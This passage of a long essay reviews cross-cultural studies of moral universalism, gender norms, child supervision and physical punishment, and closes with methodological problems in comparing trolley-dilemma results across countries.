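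The researchers measured universalism by the share that went to the more distant person, so 50 per cent means an equal split. They had a simple model of the choice in mind. Suppose that someone gives weight a to the closer person's welfare and weight b to the stranger's, and that extra money benefits people less the more they receive. In the version of the model that Cappelen and colleagues use, the best choice is to give the stranger

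b / (a + b)

of the money. Someone who gives the stranger 26 per cent therefore counts the closer person's welfare about 2.8 times as much (74/26), while someone who gives 46 per cent counts it about 1.2 times as much (54/46). Doubling both a and b changes nothing, because the task measures how people divide their concern, not how generous they are.

People in China, India and Israel gave the more distant person the smallest share of the money, about 26 per cent on average, and people in Ethiopia gave the largest, 46 per cent. The average respondent gave 37 per cent. About a quarter of respondents always divided the money equally, and 6 per cent always gave everything to the closer person.

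Countries resembled one another more in whom their respondents favoured. Respondents favoured relatives more than any other group in 55 of the 60 countries, and friends came second in 42. This fits the theory of morality as cooperation, according to which people everywhere consider it good to help their family. Differences between individuals were also much larger than differences between countries. A respondent's country accounted for only 8.4 per cent of the variation in universalism, although some of the rest must come from careless or confused answers.

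People may favour their relatives while believing that they should not, so the researchers asked half of the respondents to divide the money in the way they thought was morally right. This reduced the closer person's share by only 0.6 percentage points, from 63.4 per cent. Telling people to assume that both recipients were equally good people had no clear effect either. Many people apparently believe that loyalty justifies giving more to those close to them, whether or not those people deserve it more.

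### Is the rich West unusually universalist?

The survey contradicts the argument by Henrich and others that people in rich Western countries are unusually willing to treat strangers like members of their own group. Richer countries were, if anything, slightly less universalist (the correlation between universalism and income per person was −0.24). Norway ranked highest among the rich Western countries but came behind 16 other countries, including Kenya, Iraq, Peru and Nigeria. Germany and France ranked in the lower half.

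Western Europeans treated foreigners comparatively well. People in richer countries were less universalist when choosing between, for example, a neighbour and a stranger from the same country (−0.43), but a country's income was unrelated to how its people divided money between a compatriot and a foreigner (−0.01).

The managers in Canada, Switzerland and the United States who would refuse to lie in court for a friend may be showing respect for courts and rules rather than equal concern for strangers. When no rule was at stake, people in rich Western countries favoured those close to them about as much as people elsewhere did.

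In rich Western countries, people with college degrees and people in big cities were more universalist than their compatriots, but in low- and middle-income countries they were less so, which shows the risk of generalising from the West. An online study that mainly attracts educated city-dwellers could therefore find the West more universalist than the rest of the world even if national averages showed no such gap.

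Cappelen and colleagues also found evidence that institutions influence universalism. People who had lived under democracy for more of their lives tended to be more universalist, after accounting for differences between countries and age groups. Immigrants from more democratic places also tended to be more universalist than other immigrants in the same country. As the kinship theory predicts, universalism was lower in countries with traditionally close-knit families, at least after controlling for income. These results support the cultural-shaping view, although the evidence about kinship is only a correlation.

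### Problems with the measure

In the money task, about 7 per cent of respondents repeatedly gave more to the stranger than to their own relative or neighbour, and the most common pattern among them was to give the stranger everything. Yet among people who gave strangers more than half, those who gave the most were the least likely to say that they had recently helped a stranger. Cappelen and colleagues concluded that many had confused the two recipients or that interviewers had recorded the answers backwards, so they reversed these respondents' answers. The results were similar without this correction, except that the comparison of people with different experience of democracy was no longer statistically significant.

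*How to properly measure moral universalism*, by Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2026), raises a more basic problem, which is that the "stranger" may belong to the respondent's own group. About 70 per cent of Americans are Christian, so a Christian American who divides money between a fellow Christian and a random American is probably dividing it between two Christians. Suppose that she would give a non-Christian only 20 per cent and would split the money equally with any Christian. If she averages over the possibilities, she will give the random American

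0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 41 per cent.

Someone who strongly favours her own religion will still look fairly universalist if most people in her country share it. The questions about religion and ethnic background could therefore make a country look more universalist simply because most people there share a religion or ethnicity. The question about relatives avoids this problem, since a random stranger is almost never a relative.

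The criticism does not explain the low scores of China and India. A random person from anywhere has a fairly high chance of being Chinese or Indian, which should make respondents in those countries look more universalist. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne also object to asking people to assume that both recipients have the same income, because the same income buys more in some countries than in others. This objection applies mainly to an earlier American study. The global survey specified the same standard of living instead, which meets much of the objection, though two people who live equally well can still differ in social standing in their own countries.

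### Harm by relatives and strangers

A person may give more money to a brother than to a stranger without thinking it is acceptable for the brother to hurt people. In *Does it matter who harmed whom?*, McKee, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether people judge harm differently when a relative causes it or suffers it. They recruited 6,354 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, Romania, Brazil, South Korea and China. Each participant read four short stories about either physical harm, such as a woman pouring hot coffee on a man who insulted her, or emotional harm, such as a woman mocking a man whose girlfriend has left him. The wrongdoer and the victim could each be a relative of the participant or a stranger. Participants rated how wrong the behaviour was from 1 to 100.

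The table compares the ratings with those for a relative who harms another relative, among participants who felt equally close to the wrongdoer and the victim.

| Who harms whom | Physical harm | Emotional harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger harms relative | +3.9 | +2.9 |
| Relative harms stranger | +0.1 | +3.5 |
| Stranger harms stranger | −2.3 | −1.9 |

McKee and colleagues conclude that people generally judge harm more severely when an outsider causes it or an insider suffers it, but their figures support a narrower conclusion. When the victim was a relative, participants judged a stranger more harshly than another relative. When the victim was a stranger, they judged their own relative more harshly than another stranger, by 2.3 points for physical harm and 5.3 points for emotional harm. Perhaps people feel responsible for how their relatives treat outsiders. Some earlier studies also found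 that people can be especially hard on members of their own group who break its norms, which psychologists call the black sheep effect.

The victim's identity mattered most when the wrongdoer was a stranger. Participants judged a stranger's attack on a relative about 6 points more harshly than the same attack on another stranger. Most traditional Western moral theories hold that the identity of the people involved should make no direct difference to how wrong an act is. The participants were not quite so impartial, but their favouritism was modest, at least compared with the differences between countries, whose average ratings varied by as much as 16 points.

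Collectivism did not explain these differences between countries. Brazilians gave the harshest ratings. South Koreans judged much as Romanians did. Chinese participants were considerably milder than South Koreans, although the two countries have similar collectivism scores. For emotional harm, Chinese ratings were almost the same as those from the United States, one of the most individualistic countries.

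The study is less informative about whether loyalty matters more in some countries than in others. The main statistical analysis allowed for differences between countries in how harshly participants judged harm overall, but assumed that the gap between relatives and strangers was the same in all six. It therefore cannot show whether Chinese participants, for example, protected their relatives more than Britons did.

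### Women's right to work and priority in hiring

The 2020 Gallup poll also asked about preference for women. *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 66,214 people in the same 60 countries. Each respondent heard one of two statements, chosen at random. The first was that women should be free to work outside the home, and the second was that public and private employers should favour women when they fill leadership jobs. Someone who thinks that sex is irrelevant to work would presumably agree with the first statement but might agree or disagree with the second, depending on whether they think past or present disadvantage justifies preference.

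A majority in every country supported women's freedom to work, and average support was 91 per cent. Support was lowest in Pakistan (61 per cent) and Indonesia (66 per cent) and almost unanimous in the United States and the Netherlands. Men were least supportive in Algeria, but 54 per cent of them still agreed.

Priority in hiring divided people much more. On average 67 per cent supported it, but support was over 93 per cent in India and South Africa and under 30 per cent in South Korea and the Czech Republic. Support was lower in countries where women were closer to equality with men. In the least equal third of countries, 71 per cent of men and 87 per cent of women supported it, compared with 42 per cent of men and 54 per cent of women in the most equal third.

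This pattern would arise if people everywhere thought that preference could make up for disadvantage, but women were more disadvantaged in some countries than in others. India and the Czech Republic could then disagree because of different circumstances rather than different principles. But interviewers did not ask for reasons. People may also support priority for women because they think women make more honest leaders, or oppose it because they think employers should never consider sex. Algeria does not fit the pattern, since women there are far from equal but only 14 per cent of men supported the policy.

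### What people think others believe

After giving their own opinion, respondents guessed how many out of 100 men and 100 women in their country would agree with the statement. The table gives averages across countries.

| Statement | Group | Actual support | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women should be free to work outside the home | Women | 94% | 81% |
| | Men | 88% | 60% |
| Women should have priority for leadership jobs | Women | 73% | about 73% |
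| | Men | 60% | 42% |

People underestimated support for women's freedom to work in every country, and they were most mistaken about men. In Tanzania and Turkey, more than 80 per cent of men supported it, but respondents thought that most men did not. On priority in hiring, people in the least equal countries underestimated both men's and women's support, while people in the most equal countries overestimated women's support by about 13 percentage points. Canadians thought that almost 70 per cent of women in Canada favoured the policy, but most women did not.

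Bursztyn and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to people overestimating how common the minority opinion is and exaggerating how much men's and women's opinions differ. As a result, guesses varied much less between countries than actual opinion did. Where support for priority in hiring was 10 percentage points higher, the average guess was only about 2.5 points higher. The errors may also arise because opinion changed faster than people noticed, or because news media give both sides equal attention even when one is much smaller.

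Another possible explanation is that respondents hid their own views, in which case the guesses were accurate and the reported support was too high. To check this, the researchers asked some people how many others would say they agreed, and asked the rest how many would truly agree. The answers were almost the same. This is only indirect evidence, because people who hide their own opinion might not suspect others of doing so. But more private ways of asking produced similar levels of support for women's freedom to work in Saudi Arabia and for priority in hiring in the United States.

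These misperceptions matter because norms depend partly on what people expect others to approve of. A man who thinks his wife should be free to take a job may still discourage her if he believes other men would disapprove. If enough men do this, few wives will work and the norm will seem widely supported, even though most men privately reject it. An anthropologist who only watched how families behaved could easily mistake such a norm for a shared moral judgement.

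Correct information can change these beliefs, at least in the short term. In an experiment with about 500 people in Texas, Bursztyn and colleagues told some participants how many American men and women supported priority for women in hiring. Support among men was about 11 percentage points higher than participants had thought, and those given the information raised their estimates for men in Texas and for their male co-workers by almost 8 points.

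## What counts as keeping a child safe

Almost everyone agrees that adults should protect children, but people disagree about which dangers matter, how much risk a child may take to learn something, and whether a parent who slaps a child is protecting or harming them. Parents also act partly on what they expect others to approve of, and neighbours are often quick to comment on how closely someone watches a child.

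### Going out alone

Shaw, Bicket and colleagues (2015), in *Children's Independent Mobility*, surveyed 18,303 children aged 7 to 15 and 12,128 adults, mostly parents, in 16 countries. They asked whether the children could do things such as cross main roads, go home from school, take local buses and go out after dark without an adult. They then ranked the countries, giving each age equal weight so that a country would not appear more permissive just because its sample had more older children.

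Finnish children had the most independence by a wide margin. At seven, most could already walk or cycle to nearby places alone, and at eight most could go home from school alone and be out after dark. Germany, Norway, Sweden, Japan and Denmark followed. England was seventh, Ireland and Australia were near the bottom, and South Africa was last. Children in the most restrictive countries typically gained each freedom about three years later than those in the least restrictive. Japan ranked close to Scandinavia, so the ranking does not follow an East-West divide, and wealth alone cannot explain it.

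The researchers looked for other explanations. Countries where more parents trusted other adults to keep an eye on their children did not rank higher for children's freedom. Fear of people in the neighbourhood was only weakly linked to the ranking. Traffic seemed to matter most. In South Africa, Brazil, Sri Lanka and Portugal, more than 10 people in every 100,000 died on the roads each year, and all four countries ranked tenth or lower. Among the other countries, however, road deaths explained little. Finland, Japan, Israel and Ireland had similar death rates but ranked first, fifth, ninth and twelfth.

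Road deaths are also an awkward measure of danger, because few children will die on a dangerous road if their parents never let them near it. Shaw and colleagues suggest that parents in most of these countries may accept about the same level of risk and adjust their children's freedom to keep it there. This would fit the shared-core view, since parents would be applying the same standard to different streets. Testing this would require knowing how dangerous each street would be for a child who used it alone, which nobody measured.

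The survey has other limits. Head teachers chose the classes that took part, the South African sample came from a small part of the country, and Japan contributed only 431 children. The questions were about what children were allowed to do, which is not always what parents think is right. Italian primary schools, for example, may require an adult to collect each pupil because the criminal code forbids abandoning minors, so a mother who collects her son may have no objection to his walking home.

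Differences between children's and parents' reports hint at what parents think they ought to do. In England, Ireland and France, children reported more freedom than parents said they gave. In Finland and Japan, children reported less. Children may boast, and parents may want to seem responsible. If so, parents in England apparently think it is responsible to keep children close, while those in Finland think children should have more freedom.

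### England from 1971 to 2010

Researchers had asked English children similar questions in 1971 and 1990, and German children in 1990. The table shows the percentage of children aged 7 to 11 who did each thing alone or were allowed to.

| Without an adult | England 1971 | England 1990 | England 2010 | Germany 1990 | Germany 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel home from school | 86 | 35 | 25 | 91 | 76 |
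| Cross main roads (children's answers) | 72 | 51 | 55 | 75 | 61 |
| Use local buses (children's answers) | 48 | 15 | 12 | 31 | 31 |

In 1971, 55 per cent of English children under ten could go alone to places within walking distance other than school. Shaw and colleagues found that by 2010 almost none could. In Sweden, the share of parents who let their seven- to nine-year-olds walk to school without an adult fell from 94 per cent in 1981 to 46 per cent in 2012.

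The English figure for travelling home from school fell by 61 percentage points in 39 years, more than the 51-point gap between England and Germany in 2010. A difference between two countries in one year may therefore reflect a recent change in one of them more than any old tradition. But Japanese parents reported that their children had about as much freedom as they had had as children, and Israeli parents reported that theirs had more.

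People also drew opposite conclusions from the same statistics. Child deaths on British roads fell between 1970 and 1990 although traffic increased greatly, and the government credited its road safety policy. If so, cautious parents in 1990 were worrying about a shrinking danger. Mayer Hillman, who began the English surveys, argued that the roads had not become safer and that deaths fell because parents kept their children off them.

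### A pram outside a restaurant

On 10 May 1997, a Danish actress named Anette Sorensen left her 14-month-old daughter asleep in a pram outside a Manhattan restaurant while she sat inside with the baby's father, who lived in New York. She later said she had checked on the girl repeatedly. After about an hour, a customer called the police, who arrested both parents. Sorensen said in her lawsuit that the city had kept her daughter from her for four days, according to The Seattle Times' *Danish Mother Sues New York City* (1998).

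In 1997, a Danish mother named Sorensen was arrested in New York for leaving her baby on the pavement. The Journal's *Danish mother says she's still stung by 1997 arrest for leaving baby* recalls that New Yorkers were astonished that anyone would do this, while Danes were just as astonished that anyone would go to jail for it. The city's child welfare agency soon told a judge that it had found "no hint of abuse or neglect". The Spokesman-Review's *Charge Withdrawn In Baby Stroller Case* reports that the agency asked to withdraw its case on condition that Sorensen take her daughter home to Denmark. Prosecutors eventually dropped the criminal charges.

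Sorensen sued the city for $20 million, and a jury awarded her $66,400. The judge cut this to $6,400 by removing the punitive damages. According to the summary in *Sorensen v. The City of New York* (Pearson, 2014), the judge thought it unreasonable to hold Sorensen for 42 hours before bringing her before a court, and unconstitutional to strip-search her. But he held that the police had good grounds for the arrest, because someone could have taken or injured a baby left on a busy corner in a somewhat dangerous neighbourhood.

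That reasoning depends on conditions on New York streets, so a Dane could accept it and still leave a pram outside a café in Copenhagen. But many New Yorkers seem to have objected to more than the location, and many Danes saw nothing wrong with leaving the pram outside even in New York. The two cities differed both in the danger and in views of what a mother owes her child, so we cannot tell from this case how much each contributed to the disagreement.

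### When disapproval raises the estimate of danger

In six studies reported in *No Child Left Alone*, Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka (2016) kept the danger to a child constant and varied only what people thought of the parent. They wrote five stories about a child left alone for less than an hour. In one, a ten-month-old sleeps for 15 minutes in a cool car in an underground garage. In another, an eight-year-old reads for 45 minutes in a coffee shop a block away from her parent.

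Each story had several versions, which differed only in why the parent was away. In one, a car hits the mother and knocks her unconscious, so she did not choose to be away that long. In the others, she goes to work, volunteers for a charity, relaxes or meets an illicit lover. Participants rated the danger to the child from 1 to 10.

The average danger rating was 6.99, and the most common rating for every story was 10. Participants thought children were in more danger when the mother had left on purpose than when an accident had kept her away. In most of the studies, they saw the most danger when she was meeting a lover, although this difference was small. When the researchers replaced the mother with a father, participants thought his absence for work put the child in no more danger than his being hit by a car, but they rated a mother's absence for work as more dangerous than an accident.

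In *Where are their parents?*, an article for Newsday, the three researchers conclude that people think leaving a child alone is dangerous and therefore immoral, but also "immoral and therefore dangerous". They point out that a parent who leaves on purpose can give the child a phone and explain when she will be back, so her child is probably safer than one left alone because his mother had an accident.

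Participants might have used the danger scale to express disapproval because they had no other way to do so. To check this, the researchers asked some participants to rate the parent's conduct separately. Among them, disapproval had a larger effect on the danger ratings. This is fairly good evidence against the objection, although people who answer both questions together may try to make their answers match. Participants might also have made reasonable guesses about the parent. A mother who leaves a baby to meet a lover might strike them as careless in general, and careless parents do leave children in worse situations. This could explain some of the difference in danger ratings between parents who left to meet a lover and those who left to do charity work.

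The high average alone does not prove that participants exaggerated, because a 7 on such a scale does not correspond to any particular probability of injury. Leaving children alone can be harmful. *Child abuse and neglect experts' determination of when a child being left home alone constitutes child neglect* cites studies that connect inadequate supervision with more than 40 per cent of child deaths from maltreatment and injury, and notes that experts have not agreed on how much supervision a child needs at each age. Such deaths explain why officials are reluctant to treat every absence as trivial, although the deaths do not show how dangerous it is to leave a child in a cool car for a quarter of an hour.

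The study drew its volunteers from an American online survey platform and did not compare cultures. More than 80 per cent of the participants whom the university described were white. Scientific American's *When Can You Leave a Child Unattended?* contrasts the results with Norway, where people leave babies in prams outside cafés, and Japan, where young children take public transport alone. These customs do not show that Norwegians and Japanese judge danger in a different way, because they may let disapproval influence their estimates just as much but disapprove of other things. Finding out would require running the experiment in those countries. If disapproval influences estimates of danger everywhere, two societies with different norms could sincerely disagree about the danger even where the real danger is the same.

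### Knives, fire and learning

In much of the world, adults let children take risks that would alarm both Finns and New Yorkers. In *Playing with Knives*, Lancy (2016) draws on ethnographic accounts of several hundred societies and reports that toddlers handle sharp tools in nearly every kind of environment. Among the Pirahã of the Amazon, a linguist watched a toddler swing a nine-inch kitchen knife close to his own eyes and chest. When he dropped it, his mother handed it back without interrupting her conversation. Hadza infants in Tanzania suck on knives while adults look on, and toddlers on the Indonesian island of Bonerate handle fire.

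Some parents told ethnographers that they let children handle blades so that the children would learn. A Dusun father in Borneo asked, "How can you learn to use a knife if you do not use it?" Others did so out of respect for the child. The Aka of central Africa think it wrong to impose one's will on another person, even a small child. One Aka parent disliked seeing children play with machetes but said they would let a baby do it, because a baby who saw its own blood would decide to stop. Lancy adds that children have to learn about hazards early because mothers are busy, open fires burn on the ground, and nobody can remove every hazard.

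The Dusun also believed that children die from accidents whether or not they play with knives. A parent who believes this has little reason to take the knife away, however much they value the child's life. By contrast, the Aka parent thought the baby might get cut but still considered it wrong or pointless to interfere.

Some children do get hurt. On Vanatinai, an island in the South Pacific, a four-year-old girl accidentally cut off parts of several fingers. When a three-year-old in the Maya community of Zinacantán ran barefoot through a fire, the adults showed no sympathy and said he should pay more attention. But an ethnographer who worked with the Maniq, forest foragers in southern Thailand, never saw a child hurt by a knife, and reported that all the four-year-olds could skin and gut small animals.

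Such observations cannot establish how risky the practice is. Ethnographers rarely count injuries, one visitor may see too few children to witness a rare accident, and Lancy chose the examples to illustrate a pattern. But studies that do count injuries have linked less adult supervision to more frequent and more severe injuries in young children, according to research cited in *Nonadult Supervision of Children in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, an analysis of surveys from 61 countries. The paper also notes that children without an adult may be alone or with other children. In many societies, older siblings look after younger ones, normally within earshot of adults.

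The same parents can be strict about other dangers. Tsimane' hunters in Bolivia avoid taking young children into the forest, partly because it is dangerous and partly because noise would scare the animals. Some Chewong parents in Malaysia let a toddler have a knife, but give them an old, blunt one. In many societies, people wrap infants tightly or strap them to boards because they believe that free movement could deform them. Children's freedom also often ends early. Farming families may give children regular chores from the age of five, and girls usually lose their free time sooner than boys.

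Lancy attributes the protectiveness of modern Western parents to city life, higher incomes, smaller families and later parenthood, which have led parents to see children as irreplaceable treasures rather than future helpers. This is plausible and might help explain the change in England, but it does not explain why Finland and Ireland differ so much, since both are rich countries with small families.

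### Who sleeps beside whom

People disagree about what a sleeping child needs protection from. For the study of Bhubaneswar families in Items & Issues, Shweder and his colleagues recorded where everyone slept on a single night. In one family, the father slept beside his six-year-old daughter, and the mother beside a four-year-old son and a three-year-old daughter. In another, the father slept alone and the mother slept with three children, the eldest of them 14. The arrangements showed no fixed pattern, but the researchers could explain most of them with four principles: people should avoid incest, protect the vulnerable, guard the chastity of girls and women, and respect the status of superiors.

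Shweder, Jensen and Goldstein (1995), in *Who sleeps by whom revisited*, argue that a family's sleeping arrangement expresses some of its community's deepest moral ideals. They inferred the ranking of these ideals from people's choices, because few people could reliably state such a ranking if asked. For example, they had adults in Bhubaneswar and Hyde Park fit an imaginary family of seven into a limited number of rooms. There are 877 ways to divide seven people into groups, so when people keep choosing from the same small set, they are probably following shared rules.

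When rooms are scarce, people's choice of sleeping arrangement shows which rule they put first. In a simpler, invented example, a mother, father, teenage son and teenage daughter have two rooms. The parents can share one room, which leaves the brother and sister to share the other, or the father can share with the son and the mother with the daughter, which separates the couple. Anyone who prefers the second arrangement puts avoiding incest above the couple's privacy. Researchers can rank several principles from enough such choices.

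Adults in Bhubaneswar and American adults both put avoiding incest first when deciding who should sleep where. In Bhubaneswar, the next priority was protecting the vulnerable, which meant that a small child should not sleep alone. Chastity and respect for superiors came after that. The Americans ranked the privacy of the married couple second and the independence of children third, so they thought even a small child should have a separate bed or room. A Bhubaneswar mother might therefore think that American parents neglect a toddler at night, while the parents think they are teaching the toddler to be independent.

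Shweder warns that researchers should rule out a lack of space before they explain sleeping arrangements by culture. Asking about an imaginary family does this well, because everyone has the same rooms to work with. The principles are less well supported, because the researchers looked for a short list that fitted the arrangements people chose, and another list might have fitted them too. A preference for one arrangement also does not show that people consider the others morally wrong, except perhaps where incest is concerned.

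### Physical punishment

Researchers know little about how children turn out under different practices involving knives and sleeping arrangements. Physical punishment is a better test of whether culture can make a practice safe, because many studies have compared children who experience more of it with children who experience less.

Psychologists had two competing expectations. According to social learning theory, a child who is hit learns that hitting is acceptable, and this should happen in any culture. Culture matters more in Ronald Rohner's theory of parental acceptance and rejection, because a slap does lasting damage if the child takes it as a sign of rejection, and a child who sees every other parent do the same may not take it that way.

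Lansford, Chang and colleagues (2005), in *Physical Discipline and Children's Adjustment*, tested this by interviewing 336 mother-child pairs in China, India, Italy, Kenya, the Philippines and Thailand. Most of the families were middle class, and the children were about ten and a half on average. Mothers rated how often they spanked or slapped, grabbed or shook, or beat up their child, from 1 (never) to 5 (almost every day). Both mothers and children said how often other parents did these things. The researchers measured the children's aggression and anxiety with standard checklists.

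Thai mothers reported the least physical punishment and Kenyan mothers the most. Italian mothers and children gave the highest estimates of how often other parents used it, but Italian mothers reported only the third-highest use themselves.

In all six countries, children whose mothers used more physical punishment were more aggressive and anxious. The link was weaker where punishment was more common or seemed more normal. To estimate this, the researchers used a model in which the effect of punishment depends on how normal it seems:

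change in anxiety score per extra point of punishment = 2.17 − 0.80 × n.

Children estimated on a five-point scale how often other parents punish, and mothers rated their children's anxiety. For a child whose estimate is about average, each extra point of the child's own punishment goes with 2.17 more points of anxiety. For a child whose estimate is one point above average, it goes with 1.37 more points. This association would reach zero only for a child whose estimate is 2.7 points above average, who would think other parents punish nearly every day. In Italy, the country with the highest estimates, the average child's estimate was between "less than once a month" and "about once a month".

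For children's reports of aggression, the same calculation gives 1.61 − 1.35 × n, so the link between punishment and aggression almost disappears when perceived normality is one point above average. This seems more favourable to Rohner, but children who thought punishment was very common were more aggressive whether or not their own mothers punished them much. Perhaps a child can learn from other families that hitting is acceptable. Only three of the eight tests of whether perceived normality weakened the link were statistically significant, though all three were in the predicted direction.

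The findings support a limited form of the cultural-shaping view. Culture may affect how much a slap harms a child as well as what people think of it, but punishment was not harmless in any of the six countries.

Common practice is also a poor guide to what people think is right. Lansford and colleagues cite a survey of doctors and nurses in eastern China in which 97 per cent believed that Chinese parents widely used physical punishment, yet 76 per cent said they personally disapproved of it.

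*Physical punishment and lifelong outcomes in low- and middle-income countries* (Cuartas et al., 2025) combined nearly 200 studies from 92 countries. Physical punishment was associated with worse results on 16 of the 19 outcomes examined, including mental health, school performance, relationships with parents, and violence later in life. There was no clear link with the other three, which were motor skills, cognitive skills and child labour. Parents in many of these countries consider hitting normal, so this evidence seriously challenges the view that normality removes the harm.

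The World Health Organization's August 2025 report, *Corporal Punishment of Children*, estimates that adults physically punish 1.2 billion children at home every year. The share of children punished in the previous month ranged from about 30 per cent in Kazakhstan to 77 per cent in Togo.

### Does punishment cause the harm?

Most of this evidence is correlational. An aggressive child may provoke more punishment, and poverty, a violent neighbourhood or a depressed parent could lead to both more hitting and more anxious children. In the six-country study, the same mother often reported both the punishment and the child's behaviour, and an irritable mother might hit more and also describe her child in worse terms. The link was weaker when the children rated themselves. For aggression, the average figure was 1.61 on the child's own report and 3.08 on the mother's, though the two checklists are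 not identical.

Combining 200 studies makes the estimate more precise, but if most of the studies have the same bias, the combined result will have it too. Studies that follow children over time are more informative, because researchers can compare children who behaved equally badly at the start and see whether those whose parents hit them got worse. Researchers can't ethically assign parents to hit their children, but they can randomly offer some parents a course in other forms of discipline. If the children's behaviour improves, that is evidence that hitting was making it worse, though such courses usually change other things too.

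In one American study that Lansford and colleagues describe, white children who had experienced more physical punishment behaved worse as adolescents, while Black children who had experienced more of it behaved better. The usual explanation is that such punishment was more normal in Black families. This result is hard to reconcile with an effect of the same size everywhere. But the study was correlational, so it cannot show that punishment helped the Black children or harmed the white ones.

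The evidence that hitting causes harm is therefore strong but not conclusive, and it does not show that hitting is equally harmful everywhere. A parent does not need to settle either point, because the studies give good reason to expect some harm and almost no reason to expect a lasting benefit. This counts against hitting unless one thinks that children deserve it or that parents have a right to do it.

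On whether outsiders should intervene, Lansford and colleagues think that parents within a culture will usually strike a reasonable balance between short-term pain and long-term good. They give ear piercing and male circumcision as examples of painful practices that Americans accept. But they think some practices, such as female circumcision, call for a global standard no matter how many people approve of them locally. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives this idea some legal basis.

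### Harm to children online

People in different countries agree more readily about the gravest harms. Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, asked 1,696 internet users in eight countries to rate how harmful different kinds of online content were. People in different countries often disagreed about which content was worse, but they rated the sexual exploitation of children among the most serious kinds. In every country, people also rated the worst content as far more harmful than less serious content. The agreement about child exploitation is consistent with the preference for sparing children in the Moral Machine.

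The survey covered only internet users in eight countries, and ratings of harm do not show what people would do about it. Still, the agreement about sexual exploitation is unsurprising, because nobody can plausibly claim that it is for the child's good. A parent who gives a child a knife, leaves a baby in a pram outside a café or slaps a child can make that claim and be believed.

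## Whether the measured differences between countries are real

Even if the published figures are accurate, they may not show that people in two countries judge differently. One country's volunteers may have been younger, its questionnaire may have used a stronger word for "wrong", or its people may avoid the ends of a scale. Such problems distort a comparison only if they affect countries unequally. If young volunteers inflated every country's average by ten points, the differences between countries would still be correct.

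### Who answers a viral experiment

The 70,000 people who answered the three trolley questions did so on a website that spread partly through friends, as Awad and colleagues gave visitors a link to share at the end of a session. Friends tend to be alike in age, education and interests. Of the roughly 20,000 visitors who described themselves in a survey, three quarters were men, three quarters were under 32 and 73 per cent were college-educated. They also leaned left and averaged 25 on a religiosity scale from 0 to 100. Such a sample can distort the results for different countries in opposite directions. In the Gallup survey about dividing money, graduates differed from their compatriots in one direction in rich Western countries and in the other direction in poorer ones.

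Researchers can partly correct for this by reweighting, which means counting some answers more than others until the sample matches the population. Suppose that 75 per cent of a country's visitors are men, and that 56 per cent of the men and 44 per cent of the women would push the man off the footbridge. The raw figure is 53 per cent. If half the population is male, each man should count 0.5/0.75 = 0.67 times and each woman 0.5/0.25 = 2 times, which brings the figure down to 50 per cent.

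In the Moral Machine's dilemmas about cars, reweighting by sex, age or religiosity could change how strong a worldwide preference looks, but not its direction, because all these groups favoured the same side on average. But country rankings depend on the strength of preferences, so reweighting could change them. Reweighting can also adjust only for characteristics that visitors reported. A 70-year-old farmer who spends an evening answering these dilemmas is probably not typical of 70-year-old farmers, and giving his answers more weight doesn't correct for that.

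It is better to ask people chosen at random, as Ahlenius and Tännsjö did with samples of about 1,000 people in the United States, China and Russia. In all three countries, more people accepted the sacrifice in Switch than in Loop, as on the website, and Americans accepted it more often than the Chinese did. But only 39 per cent of the Americans accepted the push in Footbridge, compared with an average of 51 per cent across 42 countries on the website, where American visitors were among the more accepting Westerners. The website's results seem to put the cases in the right order but to overstate how many people would accept the push.

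The Gallup surveys on dividing money and on women's work used nationally representative samples, so self-selection is a much weaker objection to them.

### Answering in a foreign language

In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) gave the Footbridge story to 317 people in four countries, randomly assigning each person to read it in their native language or in one they had learned later. In their native language, 20 per cent would push the man, compared with 33 per cent in the foreign language. In a second experiment, with 725 students who spoke English and Spanish, the figures were 18 and 44 per cent. About 80 per cent accepted the sacrifice in Switch in either language.

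The second experiment also tested whether Spanish or English brings to mind the norms of the societies that speak it. Among native English speakers, 18 per cent would push the man when asked in English and 40 per cent when asked in Spanish. Among native Spanish speakers, 19 per cent would push him when asked in Spanish and 47 per cent when asked in English. Both groups were therefore more willing to push in a foreign language, whichever language that was. Students misunderstanding the story and guessing does not explain the result, because guessing would have pulled the answers to Switch down towards 50 per cent.

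Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction to pushing someone. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found that it weakened emotions in both Switch and Footbridge but changed only the answers to Footbridge. They suggest that people recall moral and social norms less easily in a foreign language. That would fit the cultural-shaping view fairly well, since most people learn their norms in their first language.

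A shift of 26 percentage points is larger than the 17-point gap between Americans and Chinese in Ahlenius and Tännsjö's Footbridge results. Later research suggests the usual shift is smaller. In *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) combined 46 samples totalling 9,672 participants. For dilemmas like Footbridge, the average effect was 0.32 standard deviations, which would raise an acceptance rate of 20 per cent to roughly 30 per cent. They found no reliable overall effect for dilemmas like Switch or for everyday moral judgements. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes another combined estimate for cases like Footbridge as very small.

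Researchers also disagree about who is most affected. In Costa and colleagues' second experiment, the shift was larger among students who spoke the foreign language less well. Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021) analysed many studies and found that the shift varied with the similarity between the two languages but not with proficiency.

The trolley website offered its stories in ten languages, so many visitors must have read them in a foreign one. This is probably not the main explanation for the differences between countries, although acceptance of sacrifice did follow language in Asia. The most accepting countries there were Vietnam, Israel, Turkey and India, and the site had no version in Vietnamese, Hebrew, Turkish or Hindi. The least accepting places were Hong Kong, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and China, where most people could read the stories in their own language. But reading in a foreign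 language hardly affects answers to Switch, and the link in Asia between relational mobility and accepting sacrifice was as strong in Switch as in Footbridge. The language pattern is also absent in Europe, where Britain, Portugal and France were among the most accepting countries even though their visitors could read the stories in their own languages. Greece and Denmark were among the least accepting, and the site had no version in Greek or Danish.

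Translation can also change the question. Ahlenius and Tännsjö asked Americans and Russians whether the man "should" flip the switch, but asked Chinese respondents whether doing so was "morally permissible", as Gold, Colman and Pulford (2014) point out in *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems*. The Chinese question ought logically to be easier to agree with, since whatever a person should do is presumably permissible.

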